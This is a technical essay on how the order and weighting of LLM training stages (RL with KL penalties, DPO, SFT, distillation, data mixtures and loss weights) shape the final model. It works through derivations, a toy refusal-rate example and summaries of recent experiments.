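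The weight of each reward is $1/\beta$, so a reward with $\beta = 0.05$ counts ten times as much as the same reward with $\beta = 0.5$. A reviewer who compares two reward functions without their penalty coefficients can easily misjudge their relative importance. The individual rewards also cannot be recovered from the final policy alone, because many pairs of rewards have the same weighted sum.

Pretraining enters this objective as the prior. Writing out the KL term gives

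$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\!\left[\log \pi_0 + \frac{r_1}{\beta_1} + \frac{r_2}{\beta_2}\right] + H(\pi)$$

where $H(\pi)$ is the entropy of the policy. The base model's log-probability thus has the same role as the rewards. If the base model gives one response a thousandth of the probability of another, that response starts with a handicap of $\log 1000$, or about 6.9, and later stages have to supply that much scaled reward to make the two equally likely. Strictly, $\pi_0$ is whatever policy the first tilt started from, so in a typical pipeline it already includes midtraining and SFT.

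Repeating a stage has the same effect as weakening its penalty. *Diffusion Reinforcement Learning via Centered Reward Distillation* (2026) shows this for image generators whose reference moves along with training. After $K$ rounds with the same reward $r$ and penalty weight $\beta$, the policy is proportional to $\pi_0\, e^{Kr/\beta}$, where $\pi_0$ is the initial policy. Ten rounds with $\beta = 1$ are therefore equivalent to one round with $\beta = 0.1$. Each round may change the model only slightly, but together the rounds can push it strongly towards errors in the reward.

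### Why DPO is also a tilt

DPO has no separate reward model, but it aims at the same optimum. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the tilted policy and solve for the reward:

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi^*(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

In practice nobody can compute $Z(x)$, which is a sum over all possible responses. But the Bradley–Terry model uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, and $\beta \log Z(x)$ is the same in both. It cancels, and the probability that a person prefers $y_w$ to $y_l$ then depends only on the policy and the reference. Fitting the policy to the recorded preferences gives the DPO loss:

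$$-\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \sigma(u_w - u_l)\big]$$

The term $u_w$ is $\beta$ times the logarithm of the ratio of the preferred response's probability under the policy to its probability under the reference. The term $u_l$ is the same quantity for the rejected response.

Rafailov and colleagues also show that the substitution can represent any reward function, up to a constant that depends only on the prompt and affects neither the preferences nor the optimum. A DPO stage therefore tilts its reference just as an RL stage with a KL penalty does, and DPO and RL stages can be chained in the same way.

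The equivalence depends on the data. If annotators always prefer the same one of two responses, the loss keeps falling as the probability of the preferred response grows relative to the other, whatever the value of $\beta$. The loss then has no finite optimum, and the strength of the tilt depends on when the developer stops training.

### Tilting and imitation in the wrong order

Suppose the model has three possible responses to the earlier question about a dangerous dose of a common medicine: a blunt answer, a careful answer and a refusal. The base model gives them probabilities 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1. A preference stage favours the careful answer, with scaled rewards $r/\beta$ of 0, 2 and 0. A safety stage favours the refusal, with scaled rewards of 0, 0 and 1.

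The preference stage multiplies 0.2 by $e^2$, about 7.39, which gives 1.48. The three numbers now add up to 2.28, and dividing each by that total gives 0.31, 0.65 and 0.04. The safety stage multiplies the last of these by $e$, about 2.72, and renormalising gives 0.29, 0.60 and 0.11. Applying the safety stage first gives the same three numbers.

Now add an SFT stage whose demonstrations are 10% blunt answers, 10% careful answers and 80% refusals, and suppose the model fits them exactly.

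| Training | Blunt answer | Careful answer | Refusal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Preference and safety, in either order | 0.29 | 0.60 | 0.11 |
| Preference and safety, then SFT | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.80 |
| SFT, then preference and safety | 0.03 | 0.25 | 0.72 |
| Preference, then SFT, then safety | 0.04 | 0.04 | 0.92 |
| Safety, then SFT, then preference | 0.06 | 0.45 | 0.49 |
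| All three in one weighted sum | 0.22 | 0.38 | 0.40 |

The last row comes from maximising the combined objective, which is the two tilts plus the average log-probability of the demonstrations, each with a weight of 1. With the same data and rewards, the developer can get a model that refuses 40% of the time or 92% of the time.

SFT makes the order matter because an exact fit does not depend on where training started. Fan splits the SFT loss into the entropy of the demonstrations' distribution $q$, which training cannot change, and $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, which is zero only when $\pi = q$. There is no reference policy in either term. Write $T_s$ for a tilt with scaled reward $s$, and $S_q$ for exact imitation of $q$. Then for any starting policy $\pi$,

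$$T_s\big(S_q(\pi)\big) \propto q\, e^{s}, \qquad S_q\big(T_s(\pi)\big) = q$$

These are equal, and so tilting and imitation commute, only if $s$ is the same for every response in the demonstrations. A developer can undo a tilt with the opposite reward, $-s$, but cannot undo an exact imitation, because it gives the same result from every starting policy.

On-policy distillation has the same effect in the ideal case. It typically minimises the divergence in the other direction, $\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{teacher}})$, which is also zero only when the student matches the teacher. If such a stage comes last and the student matches the teacher exactly, the student's earlier training no longer affects its behaviour on that stage's prompts.

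SFT can be written as a tilt, but only with a reward that depends on the starting policy and cancels the effect of earlier stages. Any move from a policy $\pi$ to a policy $q$ is a tilt with scaled reward $\log(q/\pi)$, provided that neither gives zero probability to a response the other can produce. *A Quantitative Characterization of Forgetting in Post-Training* (2026) uses a reward of this kind, which is positive where the reference gives too little probability and negative where it gives too much. To get from the base model to the demonstrations in the example, the refusal needs a scaled reward about 4.0 higher than the blunt answer's. After the preference and safety stages, it needs only 3.0, because the safety stage has already contributed 1. *Supervised Fine-Tuning versus Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion from the gradient. Writing SFT as RL requires rewarding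 each demonstrated response by one over its current probability, so the reward is 10 at a probability of 0.1 and falls to 2 at 0.5.

In practice, SFT usually stops short of fitting its data exactly and leaves some of the earlier training in place. Even so, *SRFT* (2025) found that SFT after RL consistently gave poor results on reasoning benchmarks, and *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners* (2025) attributes such losses to SFT changing the weights much more than RL does.

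### Whether the premises hold

The chaining formula assumes that every stage reaches its optimum. By the derivation above, a policy that stops early falls short of the optimal objective value by $\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi^*)$, and this gap can be very large. With $\beta = 0.04$ and a reward of 1 for a correct answer, the optimum multiplies the odds of the correct answer by $e^{25}$, about 72 billion. This would raise the probability of a correct answer from one in a billion to 98.6%. No real run would achieve that increase, because the model would almost certainly never sample that answer. Some popular algorithms also have a different optimum, as Vojnovic and Yun showed for GRPO.

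Still, tilts seem to add up approximately in practice. In *Beyond Uniform Forgetting*, Bhandari, Fay and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model with two DPO stages, each using the previous checkpoint as its reference, on four pairs of objectives and in both orders. They measured the margin, which is $\beta$ times the change since the base model in the log-odds of the preferred response over the rejected one. If tilts add up, the margin after both stages should equal the sum of the margins from each stage alone. Training on harmlessness alone raised the harmlessness margin by 0.93 and training on helpfulness alone lowered it by 0.36, so the predicted margin after both is 0.56. The measured margins were 0.71 and 0.61, depending on the order. Across all sixteen final margins in their results, the predicted sum is never off by more than 27%. This is encouraging, but it does not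 show that either stage reached its optimum, because small changes to a network's weights tend to have roughly additive effects anyway.

The same experiment shows that a training stage can affect prompts outside its data, which the sum of rewards does not account for. The formula treats each prompt separately, so two rewards add up only on prompts that both stages cover, and a stage should have no effect on other prompts. Fewer than 1% of prompts appeared in both the helpfulness and harmlessness data, but training on helpfulness alone reduced the harmlessness margin. This happens because a real network uses the same weights for all prompts.

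The result also assumes that each stage's reference is the previous checkpoint. If the safety stage in the example measures its penalty from the base model instead, its optimum is $\pi_0\, e^{r_2/\beta_2}$, renormalised. This formula doesn't include the preference reward, even though training started from the model that the preference stage produced. The probabilities are 0.60, 0.17 and 0.23, the same as if the preference stage had never run.

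The longer the later stage runs, the more of the earlier stage's influence disappears. *Fast Global Convergence of Natural Policy Gradient Methods with Entropy Regularization* (2020) analyses a closely related case, in which the penalty pulls the policy towards equal probabilities for all responses. With idealised updates, the influence of the starting policy shrinks by a constant factor at each step. If the factor is 0.9, about half a percent remains after 50 steps.

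A developer can also penalise movement from both policies at once, with coefficient $\beta_p$ for the previous checkpoint and $\beta_0$ for the base model. If the earlier stage contributed a scaled reward $s_1$, the optimum is

$$\pi_2 \propto \pi_0 \exp\!\left(\frac{\beta_p\, s_1 + r_2}{\beta_p + \beta_0}\right)$$

With equal coefficients, the earlier tilt keeps half its strength. Each further stage of this kind weakens it again, so order matters even though every stage is a tilt. The penalty for diverging from the base model also limits the build-up from repeating a stage. As the developer runs more rounds with the same reward, the total scaled reward approaches $r/\beta_0$ but does not exceed it.

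The rewards must also not depend on the current policy, but they often do. Ouyang and colleagues note that a developer can collect new comparisons on the best current policy, fit a new reward model to them and train again. The second reward then depends on what the first stage produced. The sum still describes the actual run, but it cannot be used to predict the result of running the stages in a different order, because the reward models would have been different. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation also violates this condition.

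### Training length in place of a penalty

Some developers leave out the KL penalty. *Enhancing Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning with an Online Refiner* (2026) considers this often unwise, because an unconstrained model can drift into incoherent text, but also notes that the penalty can hold back progress when the task requires a large change. Without the penalty, the starting policy no longer appears in the objective, and any policy that always gives a top-scoring response is optimal, so the objective does not determine the result, even in principle. But training starts from a particular policy and stops after a certain number of steps, and in an idealised case this has the same effect as a penalty.

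The idealised case is tabular, meaning that the model has a separate adjustable number, or logit, for each response to each prompt. The probabilities are proportional to the exponentials of the logits. The update rule is the natural policy gradient, which measures the size of a step by how much it changes the policy, not by how much it changes the weights. In a table, each step simply adds $\eta r(y)$ to the logit of response $y$, apart from a constant that cancels, where $\eta$ is the step size. After $K$ steps,

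$$\pi_K \propto \pi_0\, e^{\eta K r}$$

This is the tilt again, with $\eta K$ in place of $1/\beta$. *Reward-rate Policy Gradient for Efficient Machine Learning Engineering Agents* (2026) proves a result of this form for training that starts from equal probabilities. In the medicine example, 20 steps of size 0.1 with a reward of 1 for the careful answer raise that answer's probability from 0.20 to 0.65, exactly as the preference stage does. Another 20 steps raise it to 0.93. With two such stages, the combined scaled reward is $\eta_1 K_1 r_1 + \eta_2 K_2 r_2$, so their order again doesn't matter, and when each stage stops determines the weight of its reward.

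A related method, policy mirror descent, gets the same exponential update by solving a small KL-penalised problem at every step, with the previous step's policy as the reference. According to *Approximation of Log-Partition Function in Policy Mirror Descent Induces Implicit Regularization* (2026), the developers of the Kimi K1.5 and K2 models used a practical version of this method. A developer may therefore penalise moving too far in a single step without penalising distance from the original model.

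Even if such training continues indefinitely, the result still depends on the base model. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) shows that the policy approaches the base policy restricted to the optimal responses. If the careful answer and the refusal both count as correct, their probabilities approach two thirds and one third, because their odds under the base model were two to one. The blunt answer's probability approaches zero, and if it reached exactly zero, no later tilt could restore it.

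Ordinary gradient ascent breaks the equivalence even in a table. *Elementary Analysis of Policy Gradient Methods* (2024) gives the update, in which the exponent also contains the response's current probability:

$$\pi_{k+1}(y) \propto \pi_k(y)\, \exp\!\big(\eta\, \pi_k(y)\, A_k(y)\big)$$

Here $A_k(y)$ is the advantage, the response's reward minus the policy's average reward (the paper's version adds a term for entropy). If the careful answer earns a reward of 1 and the other two earn 0, the base model's average reward is 0.2, and the blunt answer and the refusal both have an advantage of −0.2. But the blunt answer is seven times as likely as the refusal, so its exponent is seven times as large. One step with $\eta = 1$ therefore lowers the odds of the blunt answer against the refusal from 7 to about 6.2. A tilt would have left the odds at 7, because the two answers have equal rewards. More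 steps still move the policy further towards the reward, but no fixed value of $\beta$ corresponds to a given number of steps.

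## Whether the order of stages matters

In the idealised case, tilts commute and exact imitation erases the effect of whatever came before it, but only experiments can show how much order matters in real training. The cleanest test is to run the same stages on the same data in both orders, which researchers have done for pairs of preferences. More often, they keep the last stage fixed and change what comes before it, which shows only that a stage's effect depends on the model it starts from. The experiments below all train models with at most 14 billion parameters. Most measure performance on mathematics or other tasks with checkable answers, and few repeat a run with several random seeds.

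### What comes before distillation

Acikgoz, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Synergy Between SFT, RLVR, and OPD in LLM Post-Training*, prepared a student model in different ways and then gave it 200 steps of on-policy distillation. The student was the pretrained model Qwen3-4B-Base, and the teacher was the post-trained 14-billion-parameter model from the same family. The score is average accuracy on seven benchmarks, six in mathematics and one in science. The teacher scored 42.1%. For SFT, the student imitated correct solutions written by the teacher.

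| Preparation of the student | Before distillation | Peak during distillation | After 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.9% | 33.6% | 29.2% |
| 25 steps of SFT | 30.7% | 30.9% | 29.2% |
| 150 steps of SFT | 33.4% | 35.4% | 35.3% |
| 348 steps of SFT | 33.9% | 35.2% | 34.5% |
| RLVR | 38.5% | not stated | 28.4% |

A short SFT warm-up raises the peak by 1.8 points, from 33.6% to 35.4%. The difference at the end is larger, 6.1 points, because the warmed-up student keeps its gains while the student without the warm-up loses some of its own. The warm-up may not account for all of this, since the listed settings appear to allow responses of 4,096 tokens during distillation without it and 8,192 with it.

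The student with RLVR started only 3.6 points below the teacher and lost about 10 points during distillation. Idealised distillation would have made it a copy of the teacher and raised its score to 42.1%. In the actual run, its KL divergence from the teacher fell, so it became more like the teacher, but it got worse at the tasks. Its final score is close to that of the student with no preparation, as if distillation had removed the effect of RLVR without giving it the teacher's skill.

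The loss may explain this. For each token the student writes, the update raises its probability if the teacher assigns it a higher probability than the student does, and lowers it otherwise. Lowering a token's probability does not indicate what the student should write instead, so a student that solves problems in its own way may lose its method before it learns the teacher's. Acikgoz and colleagues also tried a loss that does indicate replacements, because it compares the student with the teacher on the teacher's 16, 32 or 64 most likely tokens. With this loss, unprepared students finished at about 34.4% after 180 steps, at most 1.1 points below their peaks. These were single runs, and it is not known whether this loss would protect a student trained with RLVR.

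A model that starts with high accuracy does not always lose much of it. The post-trained version of the 4-billion-parameter model started at 39.6% and lost only 0.3 points with the same teacher. Accuracy also depends on when training stops. Across nine runs with unprepared students and three teachers, average accuracy was 33.1% after 40 steps, 27.9% after 100 and 30.4% after 200.

RLVR was far more useful when it was applied to the teacher before distillation. It raised the teacher's accuracy to about 57%, and students that learned from the teacher's checkpoints peaked between 38.5% and 43.7%. Adding a short SFT warm-up for the student gave a final score of 43.8%. A reviewer who finds both RLVR and distillation in a list of stages therefore needs to know which model was trained with RLVR.

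The order of teachers may also matter. In a small case study with a 1.7-billion-parameter student, Acikgoz and colleagues repeated SFT and distillation for four rounds, using checkpoints from the teacher's RLVR run as the teachers. When the teachers went from least to most trained, the student reached 21.4% on four benchmarks. With the most trained teacher in every round, its score fell from 19.5% to 16.6%. Going from most to least trained did not sustain improvement either. But each schedule was run only once, many responses hit the length limit, and a single distillation stage did slightly better on the full set of benchmarks.

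### What comes before reinforcement learning

Acikgoz and colleagues also tried distillation in place of SFT before RLVR, with the same teacher and nearly the same prompts, and then ran an identical RLVR stage after each. Before RLVR, the 4-billion-parameter students had similar accuracy, with SFT slightly ahead on average. After 260 steps of RLVR, the distilled students scored between 38.5% and 43.1% and were still improving, while the SFT students scored between 33.4% and 36.8%.

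Each range covers checkpoints from different points in the preparation, not repeated runs with new seeds. Distillation also gave the student feedback on four responses to each prompt, whereas SFT used one stored solution. The final ranking was the same with two smaller students, but in those runs the distilled students were already ahead before RLVR began.

Acikgoz and colleagues suggest that distillation prepares the student better because it trains on the student's own text, as RLVR does. The entropies of the distilled and SFT models largely overlapped, which counts against the simpler explanation that distillation leaves more variety in the model's responses. Acikgoz and colleagues also cite a study of vision-language models in which distillation left higher entropy than SFT did but led to no better result after RL.

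Training can also skip this preparation. Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, pretrained a 1-billion-parameter model on 50 billion tokens and applied RLVR to checkpoints along the way. At a checkpoint that had seen only 4 billion tokens, RLVR raised accuracy on GSM8K from about 2% to about 18%. By 10 billion tokens, RLVR alone matched SFT followed by RLVR. These results are evidence that the usual order is not necessary.

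This result has limits. On MATH, a benchmark of competition problems, RLVR alone compared less well with SFT until Bansal and colleagues added 10 billion tokens of mathematical and reasoning text to pretraining. At some checkpoints between 4 and 10 billion tokens, certain seeds failed to improve, and the reported scores exclude those runs. When SFT used about 23 solutions per problem instead of one, SFT followed by RLVR had the highest GSM8K accuracy. High-quality mathematics also made up 20% of the original pretraining text, so pretraining may already have supplied some of what SFT normally does.

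When developers do use SFT first, its length affects what RL can achieve. In *RL Fine-Tuning Heals OOD Forgetting in SFT*, Jin, Luan and colleagues (2025) ran RL from many SFT checkpoints. Their main task was a card game in which the model must combine four numbers into an expression that equals 24. Jacks, queens and kings all counted as 10 during training but as 11, 12 and 13 in a second test, so a model that had only adapted to the training rule would fail that test.

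Accuracy under the changed rule peaked early in SFT and then declined, while accuracy under the original rule kept rising. RL recovered part of the lost accuracy but generally did not exceed the early peak. RL helped only when it started from checkpoints that solved roughly 40% to 80% of the original problems. Jin and colleagues argue that outside this range the rewards are too one-sided for stable training.

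They found a similar pattern in Qwen2.5 models that went through SFT on general reasoning data and then RL on mathematics. The averages below come from six benchmarks outside the training domain, one of which measures safety:

| Model and measure | Best SFT checkpoint | End of SFT | After RL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters, average | 55.3 | 51.1 | 54.6 |
| 7 billion parameters, safety | 74.5 | 70.1 | 72.9 |
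| 3 billion parameters, average | 46.4 | 42.0 | 43.6 |
| 3 billion parameters, safety | 65.9 | 59.6 | 62.5 |

Some large differences on individual tests don't show in the averages. After RL, the larger model scored higher than the best SFT checkpoint on two knowledge tests but lower on instruction following (52.3 compared with 61.4). RL therefore did not simply return the model to its earlier state. Jin and colleagues chose the best SFT checkpoint by its scores on tests of this kind, which slightly favours it because the highest of many noisy scores is partly luck.

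### Why SFT overwrites more than RL does

One explanation for the losses when SFT follows RL is that SFT changes the weights more than RL does. In the experiments of *Mitigating Forgetting Between Supervised and Reinforcement Learning Yields Stronger Reasoners*, RL's changes were smaller, but the model depended on them more. Discarding a random half of the total change lowered the average score from 35.5% to 29.9% after RL, but only from 29.3% to 28.4% after SFT. A later SFT stage therefore adds large, partly redundant changes to small ones that the model needs.

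The paper presents overwriting as a hypothesis and notes that the effect might reverse if RL made the larger updates. As a remedy, it proposes that SFT freeze the weights that RL has changed most and compute its loss only on tokens the model is uncertain about.

Another reason is the source of the training text. In *Retaining by Doing*, Chen, Razin and colleagues (2026) trained Llama and Qwen models of 1 to 8 billion parameters on one task at a time (instruction following, general knowledge or arithmetic) and measured how much performance dropped on other tasks, including two safety datasets. RL improved the target task with little loss elsewhere. SFT caused larger drops, even when its examples were the model's own correct responses from before training. Lowering the SFT learning rate tenfold reduced the forgetting, but the model then fell short on the target task.

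When Chen and colleagues removed the KL penalty from RL, the balance between learning and forgetting hardly changed, except for Llama models on instruction following. Changing the SFT data made much more difference. The model forgot substantially less when it generated new examples at the start of each pass instead of reusing examples generated before training.

This is surprising, because the two methods' divergences suggest that RL would cause more forgetting. SFT's divergence, $\mathrm{KL}(q \,\|\, \pi)$, heavily penalises a policy that gives almost no probability to something in the target distribution $q$, whereas the reverse divergence behind RL with a KL penalty makes it easier for a policy to abandon part of its target.

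Chen and colleagues studied this with a simulation in which one bell curve represents the old abilities and another the new task. If the policy is a single bell curve, it has to leave the old task to reach the new one. By the time its overlap with the new task had risen by 0.9, on a scale from 0 to 1, its overlap with the old task had fallen by 0.64 under the SFT loss and 0.70 under the RL loss. If the policy is two bell curves, the RL loss can move one to the new task and leave the other in place. In that case, overlap with the old task hardly changed under the RL loss but fell by 0.12 under the SFT loss. A large model is probably closer to the second case, but the simulation can only make that plausible.

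The two explanations are compatible. SFT in effect weights each example by one over its current probability, so unlikely examples have the largest effect on the update. Text from another source contains more of these than text the model has just written. Bansal and colleagues saw the same contrast on six general benchmarks outside mathematics, where SFT lowered scores by 4 to 8 points on average and RL left them essentially unchanged.

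### Two preferences in both orders

The two-stage DPO runs of Bhandari and colleagues come closest to a pure test of order, because only the preferences swap places. The margins, which are zero for the base model, added up approximately, but the full results show how unevenly a second stage affects the first:

| Dataset | Preference | Margin after training alone | Final margin if first | Final margin if second |
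|---|---|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF | Harmlessness | 0.93 | 0.71 | 0.61 |
| HH-RLHF | Helpfulness | 0.73 | 0.23 | 0.28 |
| HelpSteer2 | Verbosity | 4.05 | 3.78 | 3.78 |
| HelpSteer2 | Coherence | 0.93 | 0.72 | 1.02 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Harmlessness | 14.1 | 16.9 | 13.2 |
| PKU-SafeRLHF | Helpfulness | 0.62 | 1.23 | 1.58 |
| UltraFeedback | Instruction following | 8.2 | 15.1 | 15.7 |
| UltraFeedback | Honesty | 5.3 | 13.1 | 13.6 |

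When harmlessness training followed helpfulness training on HH-RLHF, the helpfulness margin fell by 69%. The margin ended almost as low when helpfulness training came second, so most of the loss reflects a conflict between the two preferences rather than their order. A reviewer who measured only the fall from the peak would overestimate the effect of order.

A preference does not always end up stronger when it is trained last instead of first. Harmlessness ended with a higher margin when it came first in both datasets that include it. In UltraFeedback, training on either preference strengthened both, so the second stage added to the gains from the first, with no loss on average. Order had the largest relative effect on coherence, which ended 42% higher when it came second.

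The average margin can rise even when the model gets worse on some comparisons. In PKU-SafeRLHF, the average helpfulness margin doubled after harmlessness training, but the share of comparisons on which the model favoured the helpful response more than the base model did fell from 67.3% to 57.4%. The average rose because large gains on some comparisons outweighed losses on others. In HH-RLHF, harmlessness training did the most damage to the helpfulness comparisons on which the model had been most confident, whereas in UltraFeedback such comparisons gained the most.

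Bhandari and colleagues also compared the gradients of the two preferences and found them almost perpendicular in all eight runs. They take this as evidence that direct opposition is not the main cause of forgetting. Opposition could still contribute, because a small component in a shared direction can add up over hundreds of steps. The study trained only a small add-on with about 1% as many parameters as the model. It also used only one model and one listed seed, so differences as small as that between 0.71 and 0.61 could be noise.

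### Joint training as an alternative

If later stages damage the results of earlier ones, a developer might train on all the objectives at once. Fernando and colleagues gave theoretical support for this in 2024 by proving that DPO followed by SFT can miss the best trade-off between the two objectives. Both losses in their simplified model are convex, so training can't get stuck in a poor local minimum. Sequential training can miss the best trade-off because the second stage follows only its own loss.

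An example with a single weight $w$ shows how this happens. Suppose the first loss is $(w-1)^2$ and the second is $(w+1)^2$. Training on the first and then the second, each to its minimum, ends at $w=-1$, where the average loss is 2. Joint training ends at $w=0$, where it is 1. Running either stage for longer doesn't help. Fernando and colleagues proposed alternating randomly between the losses, and proved that the gap to the joint optimum then shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the square root of the number of steps.

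They then tested the methods on Llama-3-8B, with GPT-4 Turbo judging the model's responses against reference responses from a preference dataset. The judge preferred the model's responses in 57% to 66% of cases after sequential training, 82% to 88% after training on the weighted sum, and 86% to 88% after random alternation. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, differed by less than 3 points, and joint training did not always score higher. Training on the weighted sum took up to 58% longer, while alternation added little time.

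Later experiments support part of this argument. Bansal and colleagues averaged SFT and RL updates at every step and compared this with SFT followed by RL. When both methods used one example solution per problem, the averaged updates gave a higher chance of at least one correct answer in 32 attempts at every pretraining checkpoint. But training on the UltraFeedback preferences in sequence lost nothing on average, and a short SFT stage improved the distillation that followed it. The 2024 proof shows that some combinations of data are harmful, but it doesn't show that most are. Bhandari and colleagues also point out that sequential training lets a developer add a new preference without retraining from scratch.

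### Order within a single stage

The objective of an RL stage is an average over prompts, so it doesn't specify an order, but training still happens in one. GRPO provides no learning signal when the responses sampled for a prompt are all right or all wrong, so the prompts and responses that the model learns from change as it improves.

In *Endogenous Forgetting in RL Post-Training*, Shen, Milani and colleagues (2026) isolated this effect. They collected the successful responses from GRPO runs and used them as SFT examples for the original model, once in the order they had appeared and once shuffled, with all other settings the same. They measured forgetting as the model's best success rate on each prompt during training minus its final rate, averaged over prompts.

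The order of training clearly mattered in these experiments. The original order caused more forgetting than a shuffled order in all six combinations of model and task. For a 3-billion-parameter Qwen model on mathematics, shuffling reduced forgetting from 7.9 points to 3.6. It also raised final accuracy from 23.2% to 26.0%, and the chance of at least one correct answer in 64 attempts from 51.9% to 59.4%. However, the original order produced larger gains during training in all six cases, and in two of them it also gave higher final accuracy.

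These results are compatible with the finding that RL causes little forgetting compared with SFT. Chen and colleagues measured the effect on other tasks, while Shen and colleagues followed individual prompts within the same task, where average accuracy can rise even as the model starts failing problems it used to solve.

Shuffling is impossible in a live RL run because the later responses do not yet exist. Shen and colleagues instead added an SFT loss on the model's earlier successes, weighted at 0.1, to each RL step. This replay reduced forgetting in seven of eight settings. For an 8-billion-parameter model on mathematics, forgetting fell from 17.5 to 4.5 points and final accuracy rose from 34.4% to 41.3%. In the remaining setting, a puzzle in which letters stand for digits, the model forgot little under ordinary RL because it stopped learning early. It reached 31.8% accuracy, compared with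 58.6% with replay.

A KL penalty towards the base model was a less reliable remedy. It can protect only behaviour that the base model already had, and at high learning rates it did not consistently prevent training from collapsing. Replay makes the objective harder for a reviewer to write down, because the stage then maximises expected reward plus a small imitation term whose examples depend on the run's own history.

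## Data mixture weights compared with loss weights

A developer can make one source of training data count for more by showing the model more of it or by multiplying its loss by a larger number. The two changes can have the same effect on the formula for the objective, but they usually produce different models.

### Why a mixture weight is a coefficient

Suppose the training text comes from several sources, and each example has probability $m_i$ of coming from source $i$. These probabilities are the mixture weights. As Chen, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *Data Mixing for Large Language Models Pretraining*, explain, the distribution of the training data is then an average of the sources' distributions, weighted by $m_i$. The expected loss is the same weighted average of the losses on the individual sources:

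$$L(\theta) = \sum_i m_i L_i(\theta)$$

Each mixture weight $m_i$ is therefore a coefficient of the objective, like $\gamma$ in the InstructGPT formula. A loss weight $w_i$ multiplies the loss on source $i$, so the coefficient becomes $c_i = m_i w_i$. A mixture weight of 10% with a loss weight of 1 gives the same coefficient as a mixture weight of 5% with a loss weight of 2.

These coefficients can differ greatly from the sources' shares of the data. *Upsample or Upweight?* (Li, Xu and colleagues, 2024) gives figures for mT5, a multilingual model whose corpus has 2,733 billion tokens of English and 1 billion of Swahili. The developers sampled English at 5.67% and Swahili at 0.5%, so each Swahili token counted about 240 times as much as each English one.

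The identity depends on how the training code averages. If it averages over the whole batch, a source's share of the batch is its coefficient. *Sampling and Loss Weights in Multi-Domain Training* (Salmani, Worah and colleagues, 2025) instead averages within each source and then combines those averages with fixed coefficients. Under that convention, drawing more examples from a source makes its gradient estimate more accurate but leaves the objective unchanged.

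How much a coefficient matters depends on whether the sources overlap. Consider an idealised model that can fit every context separately. Write $P_i(x)$ for the frequency of context $x$ in source $i$, and $q_i(y \mid x)$ for the probability that $y$ follows it there. The optimum is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{\sum_i c_i\, P_i(x)\, q_i(y \mid x)}{\sum_i c_i\, P_i(x)}$$

If a context occurs in only one source, that source's coefficient cancels out. If two sources contain the question about a dangerous dose equally often, and the answer is a refusal 80% of the time in one and 10% in the other, equal coefficients give a model that refuses 45% of the time. Coefficients of three to one in favour of the cautious source raise this to 62.5%. A real model has limited capacity and training time, so the coefficients also affect how well it learns sources that do not overlap.

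### Exposure and gradient noise

A mixture weight also sets exposure, the number of tokens from a source that the model trains on. Exposure equals the source's share of the mixture multiplied by the total number of tokens. A loss weight does not change exposure, so doubling it on a mathematics corpus makes each problem count twice as much without adding new problems.

The other difference is noise. A batch of $B$ examples contains $Bm_i$ from source $i$. If single examples from that source have gradients with variance $s_i^2$, the variance of the source's contribution to the update is

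$$\frac{c_i^2\, s_i^2}{B\,m_i}$$

Halving the share and doubling the loss weight keeps $c_i$ the same but doubles this variance. The effect is large for rare sources. Suppose a source makes up 1% of the data and a developer wants its coefficient to be 10%. If the developer raises its share to 10%, a batch of 128 examples contains about 13 from that source. If the developer keeps the share at 1% and uses a loss weight of 10, a randomly sampled batch contains about 1.3 on average, and about 28% of batches contain none.

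Li, Xu and colleagues (2024) proved that loss weighting and resampling are equivalent when every update uses the whole dataset, but that loss weighting has at least as much variance as resampling when updates use samples. They trained models to translate English into Czech, using 56 million sentence pairs, and into Romanian, using 600,000. The variance of the gradient norm between batches was 2.25 with loss weights and 0.62 with resampling. Models learned faster with resampling, though both methods reached the same validation loss given enough steps. In runs that paired Romanian with French, heavy resampling made the model overfit the small Romanian set before it had finished learning French.

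Resampling also outperformed loss weighting in other experiments where the intended coefficients were the same. *Commute Your Domains* (2025) treats the two methods as equivalent in its formula but uses sampling because it performs better in practice. To choose mixture weights, *DoGE* (2023) trains a small model while rescaling each source's gradient at every step. That model did worse than both a model trained on data resampled with the resulting weights and one trained with uniform weights.

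Salmani and colleagues propose using the two kinds of weight for different purposes. In linear regression, where all sources follow the same underlying relationship but have different amounts of noise in their labels, the best loss weight is proportional to one over the noise variance. The sampling share should be larger for sources whose gradients vary more. They tested this only on linear and logistic regression, but it is a reason to be careful about reading loss weights as priorities, because a low weight can mean that a source is unreliable rather than unimportant.

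### One token budget, four ways to spend it

*Beyond Data Schedule* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides the most direct comparison of order, mixing and loss weights. In every run, they pretrained a model of about 1.5 billion parameters from scratch on 26.25 billion tokens of web text, which they call "knowledge", and 3.75 billion tokens of mathematics problems with worked solutions.

The knowledge test was MMLU, which has 14,042 multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects. The model's answer is the option to which it gives the highest probability per unit of length, and guessing would score about 25%. The mathematics test was the 1,319 test problems of GSM8K. The model writes one solution to each problem, which counts only if its final answer exactly matches the correct one, so guessing would score close to zero.

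| Training | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge, then mathematics | 29.45 | 36.62 |
| Mathematics, then knowledge | 31.78 | 0.76 |
| Both mixed at 7 to 1 throughout | 31.40 | 27.67 |
| Same mixture, mathematics loss doubled | 32.27 | 38.59 |

The first three rows have the same loss formula and the same token totals, but their GSM8K scores range from almost nothing to 36.62. When mathematics came first, the score reached 18.50 before the switch and then collapsed. When knowledge came first, MMLU fell by 1.63 points after the switch. As in post-training, the results depend on the order of training, although these runs are all pretraining with a single kind of loss.

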